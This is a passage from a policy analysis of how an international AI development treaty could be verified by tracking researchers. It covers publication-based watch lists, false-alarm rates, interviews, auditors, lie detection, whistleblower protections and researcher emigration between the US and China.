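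This was a modest success. The team found ample signs that the university was moving back toward general AI, but no large program aimed at it. The university had also worked openly, announcing its institute and publishing its papers. The case shows that analysts can notice open growth that others have overlooked, but a covert program would give them much less to find.

The team missed a bigger development in Wuhan, although it already had some of the evidence. While compiling grants for brain-related AI projects in 2020, it had found two large awards to scientists at a Wuhan university. One was worth $10.2 million, nearly 90 times the average grant in the sample. The team excluded both from its totals as outliers. It also missed the opening of an AI computing center in the city in May 2021.

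In a mid-2021 count of Chinese AI papers, Wuhan University's School of Information Management ranked second in the country for 2020, with 1,249 papers, and first for 2015. But publishing many papers may not mean doing frontier research. CSET's 2023 study excluded thousands of Chinese papers on routine applications such as self-driving cars and facial recognition.

The team ran both tests after the fact, on cases it chose itself. Nobody knows how often the watchboard would have raised a false alarm. Its starting list also went out of date quickly. DeepSeek did not exist when the report appeared in July 2022, so anyone watching organizations would have needed to add it within a year or so.

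### Why nobody took it over

Hannas and colleagues estimated that 11 people could run the watchboard, most of them Chinese-language linguists, analysts and software specialists. They offered to give their methods to any noncommercial American or allied organization. But they thought no existing intelligence agency was suited to own the project and saw no will to create a new one. CSET's 2023 study repeated that the center could not sustain such work alone.

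In *Comments presented to the United States Senate AI Insight Forum* (December 2023), Hannas and Chang said that no country outside China had a robust, dedicated effort to monitor Chinese science and technology. Congressional committees had liked their idea of a national center for analyzing foreign science, but it had stalled, mainly over who would own it. They estimated that the United States had fewer than 100 analysts with the necessary language skills, while China had about 100,000 people following foreign technology. Both had managed open-source collection at the CIA, so they knew the subject well, but they were also asking for money for their own field.

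CSET still does some of this work. Its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes a Map of Science that groups related research papers, and Project ATLAS, which will use language models to extract information from papers and identify emerging fields. CSET analysts also examined nearly 3,000 AI-related Chinese military contract awards. Another tool, PATHWISE, shows where employers need AI specialists and where new ones are coming from. Someone compiling a watch list could use all of these, but they are mainly meant to describe fields, purchases and labor markets. Three of the watchboard's four authors still study China, and CSET's *Peer Watch* lists their December 2025 report on AI for robots.

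Scher notes that the IAEA systematically collects and analyzes published research as part of its nuclear verification work, and thinks the practice would transfer easily to AI. In 2004 the agency found papers by current and former staff of Egypt's Atomic Energy Authority that pointed to uranium experiments Egypt had never reported. Egypt then acknowledged the experiments and said it had misunderstood its obligations.

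The Egyptian papers were informative because the IAEA could compare them with a declaration. An analyst who reads that someone has trained a new kind of model learns little about compliance without knowing which research the state has declared. The method also works only on people who publish, and a competent covert program would not publish its results.

### How many flagged people would be involved?

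Even a good warning sign produces mostly false alarms when few of the people being watched are involved. Suppose a service watches 5,000 researchers, and 100 of them (2 percent) join a covert program. Suppose also that 60 percent of the recruits and 10 percent of the other researchers stop publishing without explanation. If the service flags everyone who stops, it flags 60 recruits and 490 people who have not joined, so only about 11 percent of those flagged are involved.

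In general, the share is

(b × s) / (b × s + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the base rate, s the share of recruits who show the sign, and f the share of other people who show it. The next table gives the results under different assumptions. Each row changes the original example in one respect.

| Situation | Recruits flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 490 | 11% |
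| Service requires two independent signs | 36 | 49 | 42% |
| List has only 500 people, 20 of them recruits | 12 | 48 | 20% |
| 40 of the 100 recruits are not on the list | 36 | 494 | 7% |
| Cover jobs leave the sign in 20% of recruits | 20 | 490 | 4% |
| Secrecy spreads the sign to 60% of everyone | 60 | 2,940 | 2% |
| No covert program exists | 0 | 500 | 0% |

Requiring two signs helps only if they are independent. A researcher who joins a secretive company is likely to stop publishing and giving talks for the same reason, so the second sign would add little. Requiring both signs would also make the service miss 64 of the 100 recruits instead of 40.

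The last row is the most troublesome, because the service does not know in advance whether there is a program. It would flag about 550 people if there were one and about 500 if there were not. The service could notice the difference only if it knew the normal rate very precisely. If that rate were 11 percent instead of 10, it would flag about 550 people even without a program.

If an analyst needed two weeks to follow up each of 550 cases, the work would occupy about 24 analysts for a year, roughly a quarter of the qualified Americans in Hannas and Chang's estimate. Analysts should therefore start with a quick check of each flagged person, such as looking for a new employer's announcement, and most cases should end there.

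### Why clusters are more informative

Suppose the 5,000 watched researchers work at 125 institutions, 40 at each. In a normal year, about four people at each institution would show the sign. The chance that at least 12 people at a given institution would show it by coincidence is about 1 in 2,600. The chance of at least one such cluster across all 125 institutions is about 5 percent. Twelve cases at 12 different institutions would be unremarkable, because each institution normally has several.

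The service would also expect such a cluster if the state had recruited half of that institution's watched staff. The 20 recruits would produce about 12 signs and their 20 colleagues about two, and the total would be at least 12 in 84 percent of cases. So the cluster is about 2,200 times as likely with recruitment as without it. If the service had put the chance of recruitment there at only 1 in 1,000, the cluster would raise that estimate to about 69 percent.

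This calculation treats colleagues' careers as independent, and they often aren't. A company may go bankrupt, stop its staff from publishing or lose a whole team to a competitor. An analyst would need to rule out such explanations before taking the 69 percent seriously. Two clusters with different histories would be more convincing, especially if their members had moved to the same city.

The sign stops being useful if the whole industry becomes secretive. If every developer stopped publishing and the sign appeared in 60 percent of all researchers, the share of flagged people who were involved would fall to the base rate of 2 percent, so a flag would tell the service nothing about a researcher. Looking for clusters would not help either, since about 24 of the 40 researchers at every institution would show the sign. A treaty that restricted research could have the same effect, because thousands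 of people might stop publishing for lawful reasons.

### How concealment weakens the signal

A state can make its recruits' careers look ordinary by giving them cover jobs or leaving them in their old ones. But managers, accountants and colleagues at the cover employer may notice that someone is paid for work they never see, and any of them could reveal it. A cover job must also fit the person. Baker and colleagues suggest asking whether an organization's declared computing makes sense for it, and an analyst can ask the same about its hiring. For example, an insurance company that employs six specialists in training AI models on thousands of chips would warrant further investigation.

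Recruits who were never on the list, such as recent graduates or physicists, are harder to track. A service could watch for experienced researchers who begin teaching or advising newcomers, but it could not list everyone with suitable talent.

Ordinary corporate secrecy is the easiest protection for a covert program. Companies already hide their methods, hiring and plans from competitors, so the state does not have to arrange anything.

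### Seeking confirmation

Once a service has found a suspicious cluster of researchers, it needs evidence of what they are doing. Scher suggests human sources, communications and financial records. An informant can explain a project's purpose, which few other sources can do. But recruiting one can take years and exposes that person to prosecution or worse, and the informant may fabricate claims, as Curveball did about Iraqi biological weapons.

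Intercepted communications can be useful even when an intelligence service cannot read them. Records of who contacts whom might show that 12 people at one institution had begun calling the same unlisted office. That would suggest they shared a project, but it could be a secret weapon, a stock market listing or a new phone. The content of a message could reveal which, but encryption protects many messages, and secure buildings may not allow people to bring in their phones.

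Financial records can reveal new salaries, moving expenses and rented chips, but tracking them works better for large projects than for small ones. At $2.50 an hour per chip, a typical price in 2025, renting eight H100s for a month would cost about $14,400, which any company might spend on a routine task. The records also come from institutions that a state controls or can pressure. Baker and colleagues note that organizations can forge such documents, although forgery is riskier when an employee might expose it.

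Intelligence services can confirm a large training run most directly through its chips and electricity use. With cooling and other equipment, 10,000 H100s would draw roughly 14 megawatts, as much as about 12,000 American homes. Satellites may detect the heat, and suppliers may remember selling the electrical transformers. A small experiment on eight H100s would draw only about as much power as a home charger for an electric car, so no satellite could pick it out.

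Hiding one kind of evidence can create another. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data center underwater to hide it from satellites. Few companies know how to do this, so the state would have to involve one of them, and that company's employees would become potential sources. An underground site would need fewer specialists with rare skills, but it would still involve more people than an ordinary building.

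Different kinds of evidence are strongest when they point to the same place. Suppose 12 people from one institution stop publishing, three of them move to a town with no AI industry, and a warehouse there starts using 14 megawatts. Each fact has innocent explanations, but few would account for all three. The service might then have enough evidence to ask for an inspection.

A state that detected a violation would still have to convince other governments without exposing its sources. After the false claims about Iraq in 2003, many would be reluctant to accept one country's word. Even so, Baker and colleagues would leave spying to states rather than an international body. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies, and states would face new risks if they authorized an international body to spy on them. A country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States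 and China to watch each other, since each would want to catch the other cheating, but this would fail if the two agreed to overlook each other's violations.

### What arms control treaties protect

National technical means are a state's own systems for checking that others are keeping a treaty, such as satellites and signals interception. As Scher notes, nuclear arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START, which expired in February 2026, have authorized their use and forbidden each side to interfere with the other's. Blinding the other side's satellite with a laser, for example, would violate that ban.

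SALT I also banned deliberate concealment that impeded verification, though neither side had to change its normal construction practices. START I, signed in 1991, went further and barred both countries from encrypting most of the data their missiles transmitted in test flights. An AI treaty could similarly protect satellites used to find data centers and forbid states from disguising those buildings. A government seems much less likely to agree to leave its researchers' messages unencrypted.

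None of these clauses gives a state permission to recruit a foreign researcher, break into her phone or search her home. The treaties do not define "national technical means", but the term is usually understood to cover collecting information from a distance and to exclude human spies. SALT I also required each side to use these means in line with generally recognized principles of international law. A country could comply fully with its treaty and still imprison a citizen who had passed information to the other side.

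When China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, it declared that it firmly opposed the use of "espionage or human intelligence" to infringe its sovereignty in the name of verification. That treaty, which is not in force, would let a state cite evidence from national technical means when it asks for an inspection. An AI treaty would have to settle whether testimony from a secret informant could also justify an inspection.

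A treaty clause that protects technical monitoring may or may not cover intercepting a researcher's calls from a satellite or a listening post abroad. The equipment is technical and stays outside the country, but the target is a person, and the clauses in older arms control treaties were written for missiles and submarines. A state that objected could plausibly argue that the treaty did not protect the interception. International lawyers also disagree about how far the law restricts peacetime spying in general.

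Negotiators could adapt the ban on concealment to people by having each state promise not to give researchers false employers. A government running a covert program would probably break that promise too, but the false employer would then be a violation in itself, and a verifier could prove it without finding out what the researcher worked on.

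## What access to researchers could a treaty require?

A treaty could give a verifier the right to ask a researcher why she changed jobs. An outside intelligence service can notice the change but usually cannot ask her about it. The most detailed proposal is in Articles IX and X of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Under these articles, American and Chinese officials could interview each other's researchers, follow their employment and place auditors in their workplaces. Anyone who reported a violation would be entitled to protection and asylum.

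### What the draft agreement provides

Under Article IX, each state would have a domestic agency that keeps in touch with researchers whose work is close to restricted research. The agency would explain the rules, penalize violations and run a secure system for reporting accidental discoveries. For example, someone improving a medical model might discover a method that makes all training cheaper, and would need a way to report it without publishing it.

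A division of the draft agreement's technical body would carry out the international checks. The draft lists interviews, employment monitoring and embedded auditors as options. These measures would apply to people who used to do restricted research and people now working in neighboring fields. Article X adds protection for whistleblowers and a procedure for challenge inspections.

| Measure | Who acts | Evidence it produces | Cooperation it needs | How it is likely to fail |
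|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic agency | The researcher's own government | Names, employers, accidental discoveries | Honest officials | The government omits people in its covert program |
| Interviews | US and Chinese officials | Statements to compare with records and colleagues' answers | Access to the person, who must be willing to talk | Witnesses are coached or afraid |
| Employment monitoring | The technical body | Job changes that need explaining | Prompt, accurate reports from states and employers | A cover job looks ordinary |
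| Embedded auditors | US and Chinese auditors | Direct observation of projects and code | Access to an employer's secrets | The work moves to a site without auditors |
| Whistleblowing | Anyone with relevant information | The place, purpose and staff of a hidden project | A safe channel and protection from retaliation | Insiders are loyal, afraid or unaware |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors whom both sides accept | Chips, files and people at a suspected site | Agreement of the US and China | One of them refuses, or staff erase the files |

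The draft doesn't specify how often officials would hold interviews or what a report of a job change would contain. The hypothetical case below fills in some of these details.

### One engineer's declaration and interview

Suppose an engineer named Yan has spent four years keeping large training runs going at a Chinese AI company. When the treaty takes effect, the company stops training new models but keeps serving its old ones. It sends Yan's name, employer and role to China's domestic agency, which passes them to the technical body for the register. The company also declares that she is on the 12-person team that keeps the service running.

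Six months later, two American officials interview Yan. Baker and colleagues would limit such interviews to a narrow range of questions that both sides have agreed on, so that officials can't use them to collect trade secrets. The Americans might ask Yan what she works on, with whom and on which chips, but not how her company trained its best model.

Officials could also ask Yan to check the parts of her employer's declaration that concern her own work. If she says that her team has nine members and the declaration gives a different number, the officials will want to know what the three people who account for the difference are doing. Yan can therefore expose a false declaration without knowing that anyone has broken the treaty.

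Baker and colleagues describe a way to do this without showing the declaration to the inspectors. The company loads it onto a personal computer in a room that both sides guard. Yan reads the relevant parts while a representative of each side watches her from a spot where neither can see the screen. The inspectors take away only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the files. If the company later presents a different version of the files, its hash will not match the one the inspectors hold.

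Officials could also question Yan's colleagues separately and compare their answers. They might ask ten people five factual questions each, such as who attended a certain meeting. Perhaps 5 percent of an honest team's answers would conflict with the rest, because people misremember things, and perhaps 10 percent of a lying team's would. The officials would find at least five conflicts among the 50 answers in 57 percent of lying teams and 10 percent of honest ones. Finding five conflicts would justify more questions but prove little, and a well-rehearsed team might contradict itself less often than an honest one.

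### Who may be in the room

Existing arms control treaties give inspectors only limited rights to question people. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors may interview any current staff at a facility they are inspecting, but not former staff. Representatives of the inspected state must be present and may object to a question as irrelevant. If the chief inspector insists, the inspectors submit the question to the state in writing, and the state replies. Inspectors may note any refusal in their report.

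The Additional Protocol gives the IAEA's nuclear inspectors broader access in countries that accept it. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent because inspectors may talk to operators during their visits, but it contains no separate right to interview individuals. It mostly covers places and materials, which inspectors may examine and sample. The state may send its own officials along, provided they don't delay or obstruct the inspectors.

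In 2005 the IAEA asked Iran for "access to individuals" and acknowledged that this went beyond the protocol's formal requirements. It also tried for years to interview Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, a leading figure in Iran's suspected weapons research. Iran refused, and he was killed in 2020 without having met the inspectors.

A register of named researchers would also be new. The Additional Protocol requires states to describe certain nuclear research and say where it takes place, but not to list the people doing it.

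Under Article IX, a researcher's home state may oversee her interview to guard against misconduct. A Chinese official in the room could stop the Americans from threatening Yan or trying to recruit her. But Yan would know that her government was listening, and similar monitoring by their own government discouraged Iraqi scientists from speaking freely in 2003. If China agreed, a neutral official from a third country could protect her without reporting her answers to Beijing.

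Experts disagree about how much interviews could achieve. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programs to be effective, because both have strong precedents and can help check many kinds of claims. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect them to work only where the stakes are low. They think states would never accept thorough interviews in military laboratories, because interviews that let a rival check whether a laboratory is obeying the treaty may also reveal what the laboratory can do.

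Both studies assume that a determined state may try to cheat, so different assumptions about the opponent don't fully explain their disagreement. Harack and colleagues' objection is convincing for military laboratories but weaker for someone like Yan, whose employer sells a service to the public and has mainly commercial secrets. A treaty might therefore provide good access to company staff but very little to the people most likely to work in a covert program.

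### Would lie detectors help?

Baker and colleagues note that reliable lie detection would make interviews much more useful, but they do not recommend developing it, because governments could abuse it. Scher suggests sponsoring research on lie detection and treating even weak signals as a reason to investigate further. The CIA and the National Security Agency already require their staff to take polygraph tests, which record breathing, sweating and blood pressure while a person answers questions.

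*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by the US National Research Council, found that polygraph tests about a specific incident could tell lies from truth much better than chance, though far from perfectly, in people not trained to beat them. Screening is harder because the examiner doesn't know what the person may have done. The council illustrated the problem with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, who all take a fairly accurate test.

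| How examiners set the test | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| To catch most spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| To spare most innocent people | 2 | 39 | 8 |

The council concluded that polygraphs were too inaccurate for federal agencies to rely on when screening employees. If 5,000 AI researchers were tested at the stricter setting and 100 of them had joined a covert program, the test would flag about 80 of the recruits and about 780 researchers who had not joined. A state could also train its recruits to pass the test. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while spying for Moscow.

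In 2019 the psychologists William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the polygraph research published since 2003 and concluded that its quality had changed little and that the council's main findings still stood. Software that looks for lies in written statements is also far from reliable. In 2024 Alicia von Schenk and colleagues reported that a language model they had trained on true and false statements about weekend plans classified about 67 percent correctly. It might do worse on witnesses a government had spent months preparing, because the volunteers in the study had little reason to lie well.

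If people believe polygraphs work, the tests can lead them to confess or discourage them from breaking rules. But honest researchers might refuse interviews where a machine could wrongly label them as liars. A verifier that needs their cooperation could easily lose more information than it gained.

### A job change that prompts questions

Two years after the treaty takes effect, the technical body learns that Yan has joined a weather-forecasting company in another province. If 15 percent of 5,000 registered people changed jobs each year, officials would have 750 such reports to read, or three per working day. Most would need only a brief look, but Yan's is unusual because her new employer has declared too few chips to need an engineer with her experience.

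The United States could ask China about this under the draft's procedure for settling disputes. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. Suppose China replies that the company is building a better weather model. That answer would be plausible, because Article VIII allows research on specific applications, including climate modeling, and forecasters use neural networks.

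American officials could then interview Yan again, speak to her new manager and compare the company's electricity use with its declared chips. They could also check whether others from her old team had moved to the same province. If the findings were inconsistent, the United States could request a challenge inspection.

Under Article X, China would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the executive council's decision. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Removing thousands of chips unnoticed would be difficult, but a person can erase the records of a small experiment in minutes.

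The greater obstacle is that the council must approve each inspection by consensus. Both countries would sit on the council, so China could block an inspection of Yan's employer and the United States could block one in California. A refusal would look suspicious, but a government could say it was protecting military secrets. The draft also limits inspections to 20 a year in each country and lets the inspected country reject individual inspectors.

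The Chemical Weapons Convention makes an inspection harder to block, because it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Scher notes that no state has ever requested one, though. He suggests that a treaty could also provide for international search warrants, with an international judge approving each one. The host country would consent to the judge's appointment in advance, but could not veto a particular search.

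### Auditors and controls on staff

While officials are asking about Yan's new job, auditors could examine the company she left. Article IX would allow the United States and China to place auditors in organizations that used to develop AI or whose permitted work is hard to distinguish from restricted research. The auditors could read samples of code, attend meetings and ask about each team's purpose.

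The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at American nuclear power plants since 1978, but those inspectors work for the American government. An AI treaty might put a Chinese auditor inside OpenAI and an American one inside DeepSeek, where each could learn things that would help companies at home. An auditor who saw only code the company had selected would be less of a threat, but also less likely to find a violation.

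Scher proposes several other measures for such organizations, including monitoring software on work devices. He also suggests that at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that their organization is not doing restricted research. The model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which made American chief executives personally certify their companies' accounts, with criminal penalties for lying. The statements would cost little, and one of the five might refuse to sign. But Scher expects them to fail against a highly competent violator, who could choose signers who knew nothing about the secret work.

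A state could also offer to prove that it manages its researchers according to agreed rules. Harack and colleagues consider background checks, bans on second jobs, limits on travel and contacts, and restrictions on the devices that staff may use. Inspectors could check whether declared employees followed such rules, but they could not easily establish that there were no undeclared ones. They also could not tell whether the government was secretly influencing the declared staff with loyalty tests or threats.

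Harack and colleagues also discuss having AI systems monitor key researchers continuously. The verifier would still need proof that nobody else could break the treaty, and a database of everything these researchers did would be an extremely valuable target for spies. They think monitoring hardware would be better.

### How someone could report a violation

Suppose the weather company is a front for a covert program and Yan wants to report it. Article X would protect her if she gave credible information in good faith to the technical body or to any state in the agreement. It would also protect suppliers, contractors and officials who did the same, and relatives put at risk by the report. Her employer could not enforce a nondisclosure agreement against her, and punishing her would violate the treaty.

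Other people might also know enough to report the program. Besides builders and suppliers, Baker and colleagues list senior officials, security guards, and finance and procurement staff among the likely witnesses to a hidden data center. The program might also need someone to defeat the devices that monitor declared chips. One academic consulted by Baker's team estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, and that perhaps a handful of groups are very good at breaking hardware security. A verifier could offer each of those people a chance to talk.

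Ordinary encrypted messages might not protect Yan, because a camera could record her screen or the government could have tampered with her computer. Baker and colleagues propose regular visits to an office that the verifier controls. The company would have to send all the relevant employees, and all visits would be the same length, so that nobody could identify a whistleblower from her schedule. If 5,000 people went twice a year, the offices would receive 40 visitors per working day.

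The verifier could check the visitors' identities against publications and other public records, and test whether they had the knowledge their jobs required. If a company sent impostors or left people out, members of the group might reveal the deception. But Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a state might still deceive the verifier if it made a major effort to divide up the work and choose loyal staff.

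A program could protect other secrets by limiting what each person can reveal. Harack and colleagues describe an extreme version in which each visitor sends a single yes-or-no signal and the verifier sees only the combined results. This would make it hard to identify a whistleblower, but it would also produce false alarms. If each of 200 honest visitors had a 0.5 percent chance of sending the wrong signal, the chance of at least one false report per round would be 63 percent. The verifier would not know whom to ask about a report, so it would need a second round or other evidence before acting.

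A serious flaw in the draft is that Article X requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Another clause protects whistleblowers' identities, but if only a few people know the facts in Yan's report, Beijing could identify her from them. It could also move the equipment before inspectors arrived. Negotiators would need to exempt whistleblowers' reports from the sharing rule. Without an exemption, Yan would be safer going directly to American officials.

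### Why would an insider speak up?

Scher and colleagues hope that people inside a covert program would fear superintelligence enough to report it. The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026, shows that some people in the AI industry are concerned about its course, but signing it did not mean agreeing to interviews or employment monitoring.

Money might persuade others. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American financial reform law, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties that the Securities and Exchange Commission collects with their help. According to Scher, the program has paid out more than $2 billion. Baker and colleagues put the awards for 2023 alone at about $600 million.

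A treaty could not simply copy this system, because a state that ran a covert program might never pay a fine. Other governments would have to fund the rewards. Suppose Yan expects to lose $10 million in future earnings and thinks there is a one in four chance that inspectors will confirm her story. The reward would have to be $40 million just to cover her expected financial loss, and it would not reduce the danger to her family.

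Large rewards also encourage false claims. Baker and colleagues would therefore pay only after independent confirmation, but a truthful report of small experiments might be impossible to confirm. Scher and colleagues warn that a government might see such payments as bribing its citizens to betray their country.

### What current whistleblower laws cover

Existing laws would protect few of the people a treaty verifier needs. The European Union's AI Act extends the Union's general whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the act. These protections forbid retaliation and require confidential ways to report. But the act exempts AI systems used solely for military, defense or national security purposes. Someone who revealed a secret military training run might therefore not be reporting a violation of the act.

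California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It protects employees responsible for managing serious safety risks when they report a reasonable belief that their company poses a catastrophic danger or has violated the act. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

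The California law applies only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. That threshold is a hundred times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, so a company could violate the treaty without the law applying to it. The law also would not cover an electrician who noticed an undeclared room full of chips, because managing safety risks is not part of an electrician's job.

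Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect a wider range of workers who report violations of federal law, serious security weaknesses or dangers to the public. Workers who suffered retaliation could seek reinstatement and twice their lost pay, but the bill would not offer rewards like those under the Dodd-Frank Act.

None of these measures gives an American engineer a right to tell Chinese inspectors about a classified program. Under the Espionage Act, she could face a long prison sentence for doing so. American law lets intelligence employees take complaints to inspectors general and to Congress, but those bodies are part of the government that might be breaking the treaty. The United States and China would both have to change their secrecy laws for the draft's protection to be effective.

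### Could a citizen of a closed state use these protections?

Yan could probably not report safely from inside China if her government was running the program. She would need to leave the country, preferably with her family, or stay anonymous. Scher and colleagues would require states to offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and help with safe transit. But her government could take away her passport or refuse to let her relatives leave.

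The 1951 Refugee Convention protects people who have a well-founded fear of persecution, but generally only once they are outside their own country. Scher and colleagues think states may need to amend it, or add an agreement, so that retaliation for reporting AI violations clearly counts as persecution.

The United States has passed laws to admit people with valuable knowledge. A 1949 law allows the CIA to bring in up to 100 people a year, including their immediate families, for reasons of national security or intelligence. In 1992 Congress offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with expertise in weapons and other high technology. These laws made it easier to enter the United States but could not make another government let people leave.

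A foreign embassy can offer temporary refuge. In April 2012 the Chinese legal activist Chen Guangcheng escaped from house arrest and reached the US embassy in Beijing. After negotiations, China let him fly to New York with his wife and two children in May. His nephew stayed behind, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to more than three years in prison for injuring officials who had raided the family's home after the escape. Chen was already famous abroad, but an unknown engineer accused of revealing state secrets might have less support, and her government would have stronger reasons to stop her from leaving.

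Harack and colleagues suggest that whistleblowers and their families could settle permanently in a neutral country. They also suggest collecting reports from large groups over many days and releasing only anonymous results. Neither measure would help if the state kept anyone who knew about the violation away from the program or threatened relatives in advance. Harack and colleagues conclude that whistleblowing could be useful in relatively open fields, such as academic research in open societies, but not for checking militaries or secret government projects.

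That conclusion may be too strong. Vladimir Pasechnik worked in one of the most secretive Soviet weapons programs and could expose it because he was allowed to travel to France. A treaty could create similar opportunities by requiring states to let registered researchers attend meetings abroad. A government could still send only its most trusted people and keep their children at home, but it would then have to explain why someone like Yan, officially a weather forecaster, never traveled.

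## Would monitoring push researchers into state programs?

Monitoring intended to expose covert programs could also help governments staff them. Researchers might leave a country that treats them as suspects and work for a rival. A treaty's ban on research might put researchers out of work and make them easier to recruit. And a government that learned foreigners were watching its researchers might restrict their travel or move them into state institutes.

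There is much more evidence about the first danger than about the other two. Researchers have counted how many scientists left the United States after it began prosecuting some of them. The evidence on unemployment is limited to a few historical cases involving weapons engineers. No treaty yet requires monitoring of AI researchers, so nobody can observe how a government would respond to it.

### Qian Xuesen's return to China

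Qian Xuesen left China in 1935 to study in the United States and became one of its leading rocket scientists. He helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, held a security clearance during the Second World War, and went to Germany in 1945 to question Wernher von Braun for the US military. In 1949 he applied for American citizenship.

The following June, FBI agents accused him of belonging to the Communist Party in the 1930s. Qian denied it, but the military withdrew his clearance. When he tried to return to China, officials seized his papers and detained him for two weeks because they feared what he could teach the Chinese. The government then ordered his deportation but refused to let him go. He spent five years under surveillance in the Los Angeles area, until the United States let him leave in September 1955 during negotiations over Americans held in China.

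A year later Qian took charge of China's new missile research academy. China launched its first ballistic missile, a copy of a Soviet design, in 1960, and fired one with a nuclear warhead in 1966. Dan Kimball, a senior Navy official who had wanted to keep Qian in the United States, later called his removal "the stupidest thing this country ever did." China would probably have built missiles without him, since the Soviet Union supplied designs and advisers, and other scientists had also come home from the West. But few people in China had his experience of organizing large research projects.

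Qian had reasons to leave besides surveillance. He decided to go after he lost his clearance over an unproven accusation, and his detention gave him another reason. A researcher who only has to answer a few questions a year about her job may react very differently. Qian's case is also famous because he became so important to China. Many other American scientists lost their clearances in those years and stayed, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos.

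### The China Initiative

A more recent test began in November 2018, when the US Department of Justice launched its China Initiative. The program was meant to stop economic espionage, but prosecutors also charged academics with failing to disclose Chinese jobs or grants to American funders. *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases and 148 defendants by December 2021. Almost 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter had pleaded guilty or lost at trial.

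Several prominent cases under the Justice Department's China Initiative failed. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in September 2021, and prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen of MIT four months later. The department ended the initiative in February 2022, acknowledging that it had created a perception of bias. Chen stayed at MIT, but the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, whom a jury convicted of lying about his ties to a Chinese recruitment program, took a post at Tsinghua University's graduate school in Shenzhen in 2025.

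Between December 2021 and March 2022, as the China Initiative was ending, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin with tenured or tenure-track posts at American universities (*Caught in the crossfire*, 2023). Of those who answered, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 percent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 percent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had received federal grants, 45 percent wanted to avoid applying for more.

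The team also tracked departures using the affiliations listed on scientists' papers. In 2021, more than 1,400 scientists of Chinese origin switched from an American affiliation to a Chinese one, 22 percent more than in 2020. But returns had been rising since at least 2010, as Chinese universities grew richer, so the initiative can't account for all of them. The pandemic also separated families and made travel difficult. And scientists who felt threatened may have been more willing to answer the survey, which would make fear look more common than it was.

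### How many AI researchers left

AI researchers seem to have been less likely to leave than these answers suggest. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) starts with 675 authors whose papers were accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and worked at an American institution. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to China and 3 were elsewhere.

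About 90 percent of Chinese researchers who earned American doctorates have historically stayed in the United States long term, so 87 out of 100 is close to normal. The group is so small that, through chance alone, the underlying share who went to China could be anywhere from about 5 to 18 percent.

Some of the researchers who stayed felt unwelcome. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Several engineers also described customs officers seizing and searching electronic devices. These researchers may have stayed because of their pay, colleagues, families or access to chips. A treaty that closed frontier labs would remove some of those reasons, so the low departure rate might not last.

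None of the returnees is known to have joined a secret program. Five became professors at leading universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies and two founded startups. But a single departure can matter a lot. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and returned to start Moonshot AI, which built the Kimi models.

A larger study, Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026), shows what happened to researchers who had not yet left China. It compares authors at the 2022 and 2025 NeurIPS conferences. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* gives the underlying headcounts. The last row of the table follows from the two rows above it and the sample size.

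| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors in the sample | 3,153 | 10,280 |
| Share working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Share working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Authors with a first degree from China | 1,460 | 5,903 |
| Share of these authors working in China | 57% | 69% |
| Authors with a Chinese first degree working abroad, as a share of the sample | 20% | 18% |

China's share of the workforce grew mainly because it educated many more top researchers and kept more of them. The group working abroad hardly shrank as a share of the sample. This is hard to reconcile with a mass return from the United States. However, the samples show only where people were at two points in time, not when they moved.

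The study found 30 Chinese-educated researchers in the United States for every American-educated researcher in China, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. It classified researchers by where they earned their first degrees. Yang would count on neither side, so the ratio doesn't measure how many people have returned. News reports in October repeated the ratio but confused it with movement between the two countries. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) described one researcher in China making "the opposite journey" for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* likewise described a move from the United States to China.

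The data may also be too old to show the effects of recent American policy. Yingyi Ma, a sociologist at Syracuse University, points out in Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc khó thu hút nhân tài AI nước ngoài* that most of these researchers chose to study or work in the United States years ago. She expects any loss of the country's appeal to build up over decades.

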